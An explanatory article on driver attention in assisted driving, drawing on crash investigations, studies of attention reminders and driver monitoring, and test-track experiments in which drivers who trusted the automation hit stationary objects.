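# Keeping drivers attentive in assisted driving: commentary, prompts and checks that warnings were noticed

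## Why does attention lapse when a driver only supervises?

In assisted driving, a car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself while a human driver watches the road, stays responsible, and steps in when the system errs. Carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot, ProPILOT Assist and BlueCruise. By 2023 it was available on more than half of new models in the United States, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body that car insurers fund. Because people are poor at watching a machine that usually works, engineers and psychologists have tried many ways of keeping the driver mentally involved, including reminders, questions, conversation, spoken commentary and checks that the driver noticed a warning.

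A crash in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018 is a plain example. A 47-year-old man was commuting along Interstate 405 that morning in a 2014 Tesla Model S, with Autopilot steering and keeping the car's distance from a large vehicle in front. A fire truck stood across the lane ahead with its emergency lights on. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle in front changed lanes to go around the truck. Autopilot no longer detected anything to follow, so it accelerated from 21 mph towards the 80 mph the driver had set. It detected the truck 0.49 seconds before impact, less than seven metres away, and sounded a warning. The automatic emergency brake did not activate, and the car struck the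 truck at 31 mph. Nobody was hurt.

In those few seconds the driver had to see the truck, realise that it was standing still, notice that his own car was speeding up instead of slowing down, and brake or swerve. For nearly all of that time he faced a silent failure, an automation error that comes with no warning. He neither braked nor steered, and he told investigators that he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the truck.

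### Levels of automation and kinds of engagement

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Assisted driving is Level 2, or partial automation, in which the car controls speed and steering but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the driver may look away but must resume control when the car issues a takeover request. Findings from one level don't always apply to the other. A Level 3 driver is allowed to read a phone, and Level 3 experiments often begin with a clear takeover request, which the Culver City driver never received.

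Some Level 2 systems let the driver take both hands off the wheel on roads the manufacturer has mapped, but the driver must still watch the road. For its *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), the American Automobile Association (AAA) had six test drivers take five 2024-model cars with Level 2 systems through heavy traffic on Los Angeles highways. On average, the systems made an error, such as responding poorly to another car cutting in, every 3.2 miles or 9.1 minutes, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of cases. Errors occurred about every 7 minutes in the three hands-on cars and about every 20 minutes in the two hands-off cars.

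Driver engagement can be manual (hands on the wheel), visual (eyes on the road) or cognitive (understanding what is happening and whether to act). Manual engagement is the easiest for sensors to measure but reveals the least about attention. During the 29 minutes that Autopilot was on, the Culver City car detected force on the steering wheel for only 78 seconds, though the driver said he had kept a light touch on it with his hand resting on his knee. After an earlier fatal crash in Florida, the NTSB had concluded that steering force is a poor measure of attention because a driver can touch the wheel without assessing the road. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better measure, but drivers using Ford's BlueCruise, which has one, have still had two fatal crashes. Cognitive engagement has to be inferred from what drivers do or can report.

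### Why watching is harder than driving

The oldest explanation is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in 1948 with a task modelled on that of wartime radar operators, who waited for blips on a screen. Detection fell with time on task even though the watchers were instructed and motivated to do well, as Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues recount in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019). In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that people can attend for only about half an hour to a source of information on which very little happens.

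A highway is busier than a radar screen, so the half-hour figure should not be applied to driving unchanged. Errors by the car are the rare events on a highway, and how rare they are depends on the system. A driver is more likely to be caught out by a car that errs once in several weeks than by one that errs every nine minutes in a traffic jam, because such rare errors give the driver hardly any reason to look up.

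Drivers can also develop passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do rather than from effort. They grow sleepy, their minds wander, and they respond more slowly. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025), a Level 3 test-track study with 40 participants, cites earlier work that found these signs after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. The effect is less certain at Level 2, where the driver still has to keep watch.

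Overreliance has more to do with what a driver believes than with how alert the driver is. A driver who has seen the car cope many times starts to act as if it will cope the next time too, and checks less. In its finding on the Culver City crash, the NTSB named both inattention and overreliance, along with an Autopilot design that let the driver disengage from driving. Its evidence for overreliance was mainly that the car had detected no steering force for the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash. That is thin evidence of what the driver believed. He told investigators, correctly, that the car did not fully drive itself. Drivers can evidently know a system's limits in general and still fail to act on that knowledge at a particular moment.

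Bainbridge's paper connects these problems to the way engineers divide up work. She was writing about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could because they thought operators unreliable, and left operators the rest. The operator must also check a machine that the company installed because it does the job better than he does. Skills fade without use, so the person who takes over is out of practice just when something unusual is going wrong. He also lacks a current picture of the process. She noted that manual operators came into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the plant was doing, while the driver in Culver City had about three seconds.

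Bainbridge noted that plants had tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a written log, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were. A driver who nudges the wheel whenever a light comes on may also be responding without paying attention. Her view of sudden failures applies to cars too: only a reliable automatic response is adequate when a failure develops within seconds and without prior signs. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she held that they should not build the process at all.

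Young and Stanton (2002) proposed that a driver's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the demands of the task. Under their malleable attentional resources theory, a long easy stretch leaves the driver with less capacity rather than plenty in reserve, and a sudden hazard then requires more than is available. The theory gives a reason for adding some demand back, which talking or answering questions might do. It does not specify how much is enough, or whether the added activity would take the driver's attention away from the road.

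### How researchers measure a lapse

No single measure captures all of this, and experiments that use different ones can seem to conflict when they do not.

Takeover time runs from a takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It is simple to record, but a driver can take the wheel quickly and still steer badly. Minimum time to collision is a better measure of the outcome. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the closing speed, assuming that speed and course stay the same. The minimum is the lowest value reached during an event, and a lower minimum means the car came closer to crashing. Three seconds before the Culver City impact, the truck was roughly 35 metres away, if the car accelerated steadily. At 21 mph, that gives a time to collision of 3.7 seconds, but the driver had only three because the car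 was speeding up.

Glance duration is the length of a single look at one place. It matters separately from total looking time, because ten one-second looks at a screen carry very different risks from one ten-second look. Researchers often ask drivers to rate their own sleepiness, commonly on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from extremely alert to fighting sleep. Being asked may wake the driver a little.

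Probes of situation awareness test whether the driver knows what is going on. In a simulator, the experimenter can freeze the drive, blank the screen and ask where the other vehicles were and what they were about to do. On a real road, the experimenter can't pause the traffic, and so must ask while the car is moving or rely on the driver's memory afterwards.

### What drivers do on real roads

Simulator experiments have tended to support the view that attention lapses when a driver only supervises. Measurements on public roads are more mixed, and one of the most careful studies provides evidence against it.

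In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) tested 30 people with no experience of Level 2 systems in cars of model years 2017 and 2018 on two interstates near Salt Lake City. Each person drove both manually and with the automation on. Every three to five seconds, a device taped to the forearm vibrated, and the driver pressed a button against the wheel. This Detection Response Task is a standard measure of workload because drivers respond more slowly when driving demands more of them. The participants then used the cars for their commutes for six to eight weeks and repeated the test.

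| Mean response time (milliseconds) | Manual, first session | Level 2, first session | Manual, after 6–8 weeks | Level 2, after 6–8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15, straight and busy | 431 | 476 | 419 | 439 |
| I-80, winding and mountainous | 435 | 483 | 434 | 479 |

Drivers responded to the vibrations more slowly under automation in every comparison, and they also missed more of them. Strayer and colleagues take this to mean that supervising the car was more work than driving it, and that drivers paid more attention to the road while supervising. Practice narrowed the gap in response time between the two modes only on the easy road, from 45 to 20 milliseconds. The researchers interpret this as a sign that drivers paid less attention to the driving as the system became familiar.

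The effect was small, and scalp electrodes showed no difference between manual and assisted driving in workload or visual engagement. The test was also less monotonous than an ordinary drive can be, because a researcher sat in the car throughout and drivers felt a buzz on the arm every few seconds. If Young and Stanton are right that capacity shrinks when demand is low, an underloaded driver might also press late, so the experiment cannot fully establish whether slower presses reflect a higher mental load or reduced capacity.

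Video from the weeks of commuting avoids some of these problems, since no researcher was present. Compared with manual driving, the automation did not increase fatigue or fidgeting. System warnings became more frequent over the weeks, a sign that drivers were watching less strictly. Drivers also took up more non-driving tasks, but the increase was much the same whether or not the automation was on, so growing comfort with the car may explain it as well as trust in the system does. They used the automation less when conditions were demanding. On this evidence, attention declines with familiarity, at least on easy roads, rather than collapsing as soon as the car takes over. A one-afternoon study of newcomers would miss that decline.

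In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 34 people in a Level 3 simulator built around a real Peugeot 308. The participants had no phone or other non-driving task to occupy them. They kept their eyes mostly on the road when driving manually, but when the car drove, they looked for long periods at a tablet that displayed its status and upcoming events. Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and others in which the share of gaze on the road fell from 75.4% in manual driving to 41.2% in automated driving. Neither result shows how Level 2 drivers behave, because Level 3 drivers don't have to watch the road as much. But the tablet result is a problem for efforts to keep drivers informed by showing them more, because drivers can end up watching the display instead of the road.

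### What crash records show

In July 2024, IIHS reported no clear sign that the automation reduces crashes beyond the benefit of crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking, which act only when danger arises. Crashes should fall if the automation drives more steadily than people do and drivers supervise it well. The evidence came from 2017–19 Nissan Rogues and 2013–17 BMW and Mini vehicles, which were five to eleven years old by then.

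Insurance claims for damage to other vehicles were 8% lower for Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic braking. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's Level 2 system on top of that, brought no further reduction. The BMW claims also showed no significant gain from the Level 2 system. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then studied police-reported crashes in 17 states from 2013 to 2022. Compared with Rogues that had no crash-avoidance features, those with the Level 2 system had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes, and those with only the warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer. The Level 2 system probably doesn't explain this difference, because the difference was just as large on slower roads, where drivers would rarely have the system switched on. Better headlights may explain some of it, since the difference was greatest in the dark and the better-equipped Rogues were more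 likely to have them.

None of these records show whether the system was on at the time of a crash. The comparison is between cars that have the system and cars that lack it. Most owners use it only occasionally, so the rest of their driving could hide a real effect in either direction. The finding weakens the claim that Level 2 is a safety feature, but it does not establish that supervising makes people crash. Newer systems may do better or worse.

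### Six ways to approach the problem

Cabrall and colleagues sorted possible remedies into six areas, then measured how often researchers recommended each. They ran two Google Scholar searches on keeping attention or engagement in supervisory control, took the first 50 results of each, and kept 34 publications. Three raters chose the area that best fitted each publication's conclusions, and a second area where needed. A first choice counted as one point and a second choice as half a point.

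| Solution area | What it involves | Share of publications addressing it | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Avoid the supervising role | Skip levels of automation that need a human monitor | Under about 5% | 3.0 |
| 2. Reduce the role objectively | Limit when or for how long the automation runs, or hand back control at intervals | About 50% | 33.5 |
| 3. Reduce the role subjectively | Share control, or make the driver feel more responsible for the driving | Under about 20% | 5.5 |
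| 4. Shape behaviour | Training, selection, rewards, game-like elements | About 50% | 23.5 |
| 5. Support the driver's thinking | Feedback and displays that help the driver understand the automation | About 70% or more | 34.0 |
| 6. Use the surroundings and the task | Information that ties the automation's limits to the traffic and road at hand | About 70% or more | 32.0 |

Most methods that involve talking or explaining belong to areas 5 and 6, the two that the most publications addressed. That popularity is weak evidence that they work in cars, because only two of the 34 publications dealt with cars. The others came from fields such as drone operation, aviation and power plants, where operators have professional training. Agreement between the raters was also only "fair" by the usual statistical standard, and all three made the same first choice for just six publications. The low score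 for avoiding supervision altogether means little too, since a search for ways of keeping people attentive will seldom find publications arguing that nobody should be asked to supervise.

Carmakers had meanwhile settled on the simpler approach of warning drivers after they showed signs of disengaging. Six of the seven Level 2 systems that Cabrall and colleagues examined, all on sale around 2017, worked this way. Most inferred disengagement from the steering wheel, and only Cadillac's used a camera pointed at the driver.

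## How do attention reminders work, and what do drivers learn from them?

Cars usually respond to a disengaged driver with an attention reminder, a signal to look at the road or hold the wheel. A driver monitoring system starts a timer when one or more sensors suggest that the driver has stopped supervising. When the timer runs out, the car gives a first signal, usually a light or a message on a display. If the driver responds, the timer resets. If not, the car escalates to stronger signals, and some cars finally slow down and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

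### Sensors and timers

Many systems infer that a hand is on the steering wheel by measuring torque, the turning force on the wheel. They can miss a hand that rests on the wheel without turning it, and can mistake a nudge from a knee for a hand. Some cars have capacitive sensors in the rim, which respond to touch, so a light grip is enough. Neither kind of sensor detects where the driver is looking.

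Torque sensing can also conflict with other parts of the design. According to IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020), Autopilot cancelled its lane centring when the driver made even a minor steering adjustment. A driver therefore had to push the wheel hard enough for the sensor to detect but gently enough to keep lane centring on.

A camera pointed at the driver tracks head position and, in more capable systems, the direction of the eyes. Infrared light lets it work after dark. It can detect someone reading a phone with both hands on the wheel, which a steering sensor would miss. But lighting, posture and facial appearance can cause errors, and the camera cannot detect whether a driver facing the road understands what is happening there.

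How long the timer runs depends heavily on the sensor. For AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), four researchers drove four Level 2 cars from model years 2020 and 2021 on a California toll road, by day and by night. They followed a lead vehicle at 63 mph while a colleague watched the traffic. They took both hands off the wheel and looked down, with their heads either facing the road or turned towards the centre console. At each alert they looked up for about five seconds, then began again.

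The two cars with cameras, a Cadillac Escalade and a Subaru Forester, alerted drivers after 5 to 8 seconds on average. The two that relied on the steering wheel, a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3, took about 50 seconds longer. The Hyundai's delays ranged from under 20 seconds to about two minutes, while the Tesla consistently took 37 to 39 seconds. AAA also calculated that drivers were engaged for about five times as much of the drive in the cars with cameras. That result largely follows from the difference in timing, because AAA counted five seconds of engagement for every alert, so more alerts meant more engagement.

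### Escalation and the IIHS recommendations

A driver looking at a phone won't see a silent icon, so many systems add sound or vibration when the first signal fails. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finding windows of opportunity* that starting gently limits annoyance and the risk of startling the driver into swerving or braking hard. Slowing the car reduces the severity of any collision, whether the driver is incapacitated or ignoring the alerts, and most systems keep steering meanwhile so that the car stays in its lane. Locking the driver out of the system works as a penalty. In an earlier survey that Mueller and colleagues cite, many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but felt much more strongly about losing the system.

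IIHS announced its own design for this sequence in March 2020. Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino (2021) then published the full recommendations in the journal article *Addressing driver disengagement and proper system use*. In the cars that Mueller and colleagues later studied, Tesla's sequence followed a similar order but had no vibration or brake pulses.

| Stage | IIHS recommendation | Autopilot in the 2020 Model 3 |
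|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief visual reminder | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a written instruction and a flashing blue light, for up to about 15 seconds |
| 2 | More urgent visual reminder, plus sound or vibration | Icon turns red, light flashes faster, one short tone, for up to about 10 seconds |
| 3 | Visual, audible and physical alerts together | Two short tones |
| 4 | All three, plus pulses of the brakes and a longer following distance | No equivalent |
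| 5 | Hazard lights, gradual stop, lockout for the rest of the drive | Large red icon, continuous tone, slowdown, lockout for the rest of the drive |

IIHS wanted the early stages to follow one another within moments. It also wanted cars to combine several measures of attention, including how quickly the driver responds to reminders, because neither hands on the wheel nor a head facing forward is foolproof. It recommended a lockout after a maximum number of reminders, even if the driver had responded to all of them, which would catch someone who responds promptly each time and goes straight back to a phone.

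Other recommendations aimed to prevent disengagement. The car should not change lanes without the driver's input, since a driver who only flicks a lever to change lanes is more likely to lose track of the traffic. Drivers should also be able to steer a little within the lane without switching the assistance off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* later provided some support for this second idea. Owners whose cars allow shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. This finding relies on what owners said they would do, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways.

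Mueller, Reagan and Cicchino say carmakers should adopt all of the recommendations, because adopting only some could make disengagement more dangerous. In 2020 no manufacturer had adopted them all, so the evidence for the full set came from studies of parts of it.

### Fourteen new Tesla drivers

Mueller and colleagues studied how ordinary drivers respond to attention reminders over time. They lent 2020 Tesla Model 3s to 14 people for a month each, to use as their own cars on public roads. None had used a Level 2 system before. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each had about 90 minutes of training, an hour of it on the road. The cars ran 2021 and 2022 versions of Tesla's software, in which Autopilot monitored the driver through steering torque and did not use the cabin camera for this.

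The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention warnings, or one every 3.2 miles (about every three minutes at 60 mph). Of these warnings, 72 (1.9%) escalated past the first, silent stage, and 16 (0.4%) ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts, and ten drivers had none.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders that did not escalate, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
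| Escalated warnings, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of an initial reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time for a driver with both hands off to touch the wheel | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |
| Alerts that began with a hand already on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |

Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalation fell by 64%. Both changes are statistically significant, although the fall in escalation is based on only 38 escalations in week 1 and 9 in week 4. Mueller and colleagues infer that the drivers had learned the timing of the sequence and were using the gaps in it. AAA tested a Model 3 that ran one of the same software versions. If the timing was the same for these drivers, a car could travel for about 38 seconds before the first signal and another 15 before the first sound, or nearly a mile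 in total at 65 mph.

The 26% figure understates how much drivers changed what they did with their hands. In week 1, most reminders went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect, while by week 4 most went to drivers with both hands off. Multiplying the shares in the table by the rate of initial reminders gives roughly 52 hands-off reminders per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 189 in week 4. The calculation is rough, partly because the video did not show the hands clearly in nearly a fifth of cases.

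Drivers with a hand on the wheel did not always respond, either. In eight of the nine lockout sequences with usable video, the driver had a hand on the wheel when the first signal appeared. Some of these drivers may have thought that touching it was enough.

The reminders probably got shorter because drivers had learned what stopped them, not because they were responding faster. Drivers with both hands off the wheel took just as long to touch it at the end of the month as at the beginning. To stop a reminder, they usually nudged the wheel, and in 14% of cases they turned one of the small scroll wheels on it, which Autopilot also accepted. Once a reminder ended, drivers who let go of the wheel again did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

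They also became less engaged around each alert over the month. From ten seconds before an initial reminder to ten seconds after it, the share of time they had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent on non-driving tasks rose by 9. They spent 9 points more of the time looking away from both the road and the car's display, but 8 points less looking at the display, so the time they spent looking at the road can have changed only slightly.

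Initial reminders also took drivers' eyes off the road for a few seconds, because the message appeared on the central display. While it was showing, drivers looked at the road 56% of the time, compared with 77% just before, and their glances at the display rose from 12% to 32%. They looked back at the road once the message had gone.

Lockouts became rarer, but not every driver understood what they meant. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds.

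Mueller and colleagues conclude that escalating reminders change drivers' behaviour in the moment and over time. The study had no comparison group without reminders, and its drivers were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as to Autopilot. Still, drivers probably learned the sequence, because escalations fell while initial reminders rose.

The evidence that drivers became more attentive is much weaker. The researchers coded the video only around alerts, so they could not measure attention over whole trips. They describe the later lapses as more frequent but shorter. However, most of a 38-second lapse would fall outside the coded video, so the main evidence for shorter lapses is that fewer warnings escalated. Shorter lapses would probably be safer, because the risk of a crash grows with the length of a lapse. But IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation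 systems* (2024) raises the possibility that short lapses become so frequent that the periods of attention between them are of little use.

In the same article, Mueller called reminders very effective at changing behaviour but said that better safeguards were needed to turn that change into more attentive driving. Her data seem to support this, since the drivers learned to apply the turning force that Autopilot required on the wheel.

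### Twenty-nine Volvo drivers

The Tesla study had no manual driving for comparison, but a companion study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), did. The researchers lent two 2017 Volvo S90s to 29 people in the Boston area for four weeks each, between November 2016 and May 2019. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that requires hands on the wheel and checks for them with a torque sensor. The researchers used about 139 hours of highway video to code how often drivers did things that needed both eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

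Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study. After the June 2017 update, the automated steering stayed on in places where it had switched off before, such as tunnels and curves. The July 2018 update strengthened the reminders by adding a picture of two hands on a wheel, which turned from amber to red, and tones that repeated and then pulsed. The researchers therefore split the drivers into three groups.

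| Share of time on tasks needing eyes and hands | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers), before both updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers), after the steering update | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers), after both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

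Group C had the strongest reminders and the most distraction, but too much else changed along with the software to conclude that strong reminders distract people. Group C's recruits had to drive at least 100 miles a week on highways, whereas the earlier recruits only had to commute five days a week with half an hour of highway each way. Researchers briefed groups A and B on the system's limits, but they briefed group C on its benefits and had them watch a researcher use it before trying it themselves. Group C then drove with Pilot Assist for 26 hours, compared with about 3 hours in each of the other groups. Isolating the effect of an update would have required randomly assigning similar drivers to the old and new software and giving them the same training.

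The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that experience of the highways where the system works well may explain why group C took up other tasks so early. This is plausible, but the study cannot separate the effect of that experience from the effect of the change in training.

Some of these figures come from very little driving. All ten members of group B together used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in weeks 3 and 4, so the 24.7% is about nine minutes of eating, grooming and similar activities. IIHS reported that all three groups did these things more often with Pilot Assist than without it. That is true of weeks 3 and 4, although the difference was statistically significant only in group B. Over the whole month, weighting each period by the hours driven, groups A and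 B did them slightly less with Pilot Assist on (11% of the time versus 14% without it in group A, and 11% versus 12% in group B).

Those two groups were cautious with Pilot Assist at first and much less so after two weeks. Strayer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that commuters' non-driving tasks increased at much the same rate with or without automation. The Volvo study makes it more likely that assisted driving encourages distraction in some drivers, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

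The stronger reminders may have shortened the spells drivers spent with both hands off the wheel. In weeks 3 and 4, these spells lasted an average of 11.1 seconds in group A and 3.8 seconds in group C while Pilot Assist was on. Volvo representatives told the researchers that the updates should shorten these spells. Even so, drivers in group C were doing other tasks for a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, which a driver can do with one hand on the wheel.

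### Reminders from a camera

Nudging the wheel will not satisfy a system that tracks the driver's eyes. Cameras have become much more common since the Tesla and Volvo trials. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* describes the shift away from steering-based monitoring, and European rules on distraction have reinforced that shift.

The newer systems can also act much sooner than the Autopilot of 2021. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, a test driver looked away from the road while holding a foam block in both hands. A Lexus with the Teammate system gave audible and visual alerts at 4 seconds and began to slow at 16. The Model 3 in AAA's test took more than 16 seconds to show its first icon. But a camera does not guarantee a fast response. A BMW in the IIHS tests did not react when something covered the lens or the driver's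 face.

Research published by VDA, the German car industry's association, compared hands-free Level 2 systems with hands-on ones. Drivers using hands-free systems watched the road at least as much as those using hands-on systems, and took no longer to intervene when the automation reached its limits. The researchers credit monitoring of where drivers look. They found that misuse depended more on how the monitoring was designed than on whether drivers could take their hands off the wheel. Carmakers have an interest in that result, but it fits the timing AAA measured. It also suggests that requiring hands on the wheel adds little if the system doesn't check where the driver is looking.

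Alerting drivers earlier produces more alerts, which may lead drivers to switch the monitoring off where the car allows it. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 American owners in September 2024. DriverFocus uses a camera to detect distraction and drowsiness during both assisted and manual driving, so the answers cover both. Of the owners who used it, 97% had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 28% had received ten or more.

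Many drivers thought some alerts were mistaken. When asked what they had been doing when they got an alert but didn't feel distracted, 52% said changing lanes and 37% said looking at or adjusting the navigation, radio or climate controls. The alerts during lane changes may be false alarms. The alerts while drivers used the controls are often correct, even if the driver disagrees, because someone adjusting the radio has usually looked away from the road. Better detection would not make those alerts less annoying, but a clearer explanation of what triggers them might.

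About 87% of owners drove with the system on most or all of the time, 70% wanted it again, and 63% of those who used it said it helped them avoid distractions. Only 4% had turned it off in their settings, most often because it gave too many alerts. This small group matters because the drivers who receive the most alerts probably have the most to gain from the system. The survey probably makes the system look better than it is, because only 1.7% of the owners Subaru invited completed it, and most were men over 60. Cox and colleagues asked for opinions and did not measure where owners looked or how much the alerts added to their workload.

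Making the timer depend on the traffic could reduce the number of alerts. Richard Schram, technical director of the European crash-testing body Euro NCAP, told Autonomous Vehicle International that constant warnings reduce acceptance, and that a glance away is not necessarily a problem when nothing critical is happening ahead. He would prefer the car to adjust its own behaviour when the driver is inattentive. Similarly, DriverFocus may already warn the driver sooner when the car detects an obstacle ahead. This works only if the car detects the obstacle in time, which the Culver City Tesla did not.

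## Why do some drivers crash while looking at the hazard?

Attention reminders can bring a driver's eyes back to the road, but some drivers look straight at an obstacle and hit it anyway. In three test-track experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 28% of the drivers who had to act to avoid a stationary object (21 of 76) crashed into it, although they had received instructions and reminders and had the object in view.

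### Thirty minutes behind a lead car

All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, though none developed automation or worked as a test driver. On the AstaZero track near Gothenburg, each sat at the wheel of a 2016 Volvo XC90 with special software that steered and controlled speed almost perfectly. The driver's role was to supervise, as in Level 2 automation. Two researchers rode along, one as a backup driver.

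The XC90 followed a robot-controlled car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h (43 mph), with no other traffic. After a curve, the drivers could see an object in their lane, either a full garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car, 11 to 14 seconds before they would reach it. The lead car soon blocked their view of it. When the lead car swerved around the object, the drivers had about three seconds, or 60 metres, left. The Culver City driver had about as much time after the vehicle ahead of him changed lanes.

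| Experiment | Drivers | Instructions | Reminders | Object | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief | None | Dummy car | None, because the car braked by itself |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual | Eyes | Garbage bag | 5 (31%) |
| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes | Garbage bag | 4 (27%) |
| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes | Dummy car | 3 (20%) |
| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes and hands | Garbage bag | 4 (27%) |
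| 3 | 15 | 30-minute class | Eyes and hands | Dummy car | 5 (33%) |

In Experiment 1, drivers received no reminders, and 11 of the 30 looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the dummy car appeared. Six drivers steered around the dummy car, but only one of them started steering before the car braked automatically. The instructions probably encouraged this passivity, since they described the car as self-driving and capable of the whole trip, and told drivers to keep their hands off the wheel.

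In Experiment 2, a silent message appeared when a driver looked away for 3.4 seconds at a stretch, or for most of a 12-second period. After seven seconds the icon turned red and the car slowed gently. A researcher in the back seat watched video of the driver's face and triggered these reminders by hand. The reminders worked as intended. Nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and the median share of off-road glances lasting over two seconds was 7.0%, compared with 11.3% in Experiment 1. Yet six of the 16 drivers did nothing when the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and five hit the garbage bag fifteen minutes later.

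In Experiment 3, Victor and colleagues tried to remove any doubt about the driver's job. Most participants attended a class one day to two weeks beforehand. They learned that the car would not detect objects on the road, and a video explained that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Half also received a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds, with a sound after ten. Sixteen of the 60 participants still crashed.

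Nine of the 30 drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who were not. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel 15 seconds before impact, so hands on the wheel are not enough to prevent this kind of crash. But the groups were too small to rule out an effect. The results are compatible with the requirement lowering the crash rate by about 15 percentage points or raising it by nearly 30.

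### Where the drivers were looking

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the video of the 76 drivers in Experiments 2 and 3. All but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so at most one of the drivers who crashed looked away during that time.

The drivers who crashed had been less attentive earlier. In Experiment 3, 38% of them glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not perceived the object until the lead car swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it first came into view. Some of them may have looked without seeing, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues think it more likely that the drivers were paying attention but wrongly predicted what their own car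 would do.

*Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) looked for warning signs during the half hour before the event, using data from 54 of the drivers. Three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road too little, keeping the gaze unusually fixed on the road centre, and responding slowly to attention reminders. The first was the most common, and Pipkorn and colleagues reported it in 70% of the drivers who crashed. The second is harder for a simple camera system to detect, because a driver who stares straight ahead appears to be complying with the reminders.

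An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. Tivesten and colleagues suggest that a car with an eye tracker could run it continuously and reduce or switch off the assistance for drivers who seem disengaged. The algorithm would first have to work on drivers whose data wasn't used to develop it. If it does, a car could detect some disengaged drivers well before a hazard appears.

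### Expectation mismatch

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object and expects the car to deal with it, but the car has not detected anything. They compare this to a ball that drops between two players because each leaves it to the other.

The drivers' accounts support this explanation. One said of the moment before the crash, "At first I thought, no it might handle this." Pipkorn and colleagues cite Gustavsson and others' analysis of the interviews, in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

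Many drivers told the researchers that they had trusted the car so much because it kept its lane and its distance so well. That was poor evidence that it would detect a garbage bag, because following a lane and recognising a stationary object are different tasks. Victor and colleagues suggest that the trust people gain from using a system can override what they have learned about its limits. In Experiment 3, drivers had taken a half-hour class on those limits, but the car had since driven faultlessly for half an hour.

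Pipkorn and colleagues tested the idea against what drivers did. They used the video to time when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. Then they compared the 46 drivers who reported high trust with the 26 who reported low trust, leaving out four in the middle.

| | High trust | Low trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise (median) | 7.6 seconds before the object | 7.3 seconds before |
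| Hand on the wheel, for drivers who began with hands off (median) | 1.2 seconds before | 2.4 seconds before |
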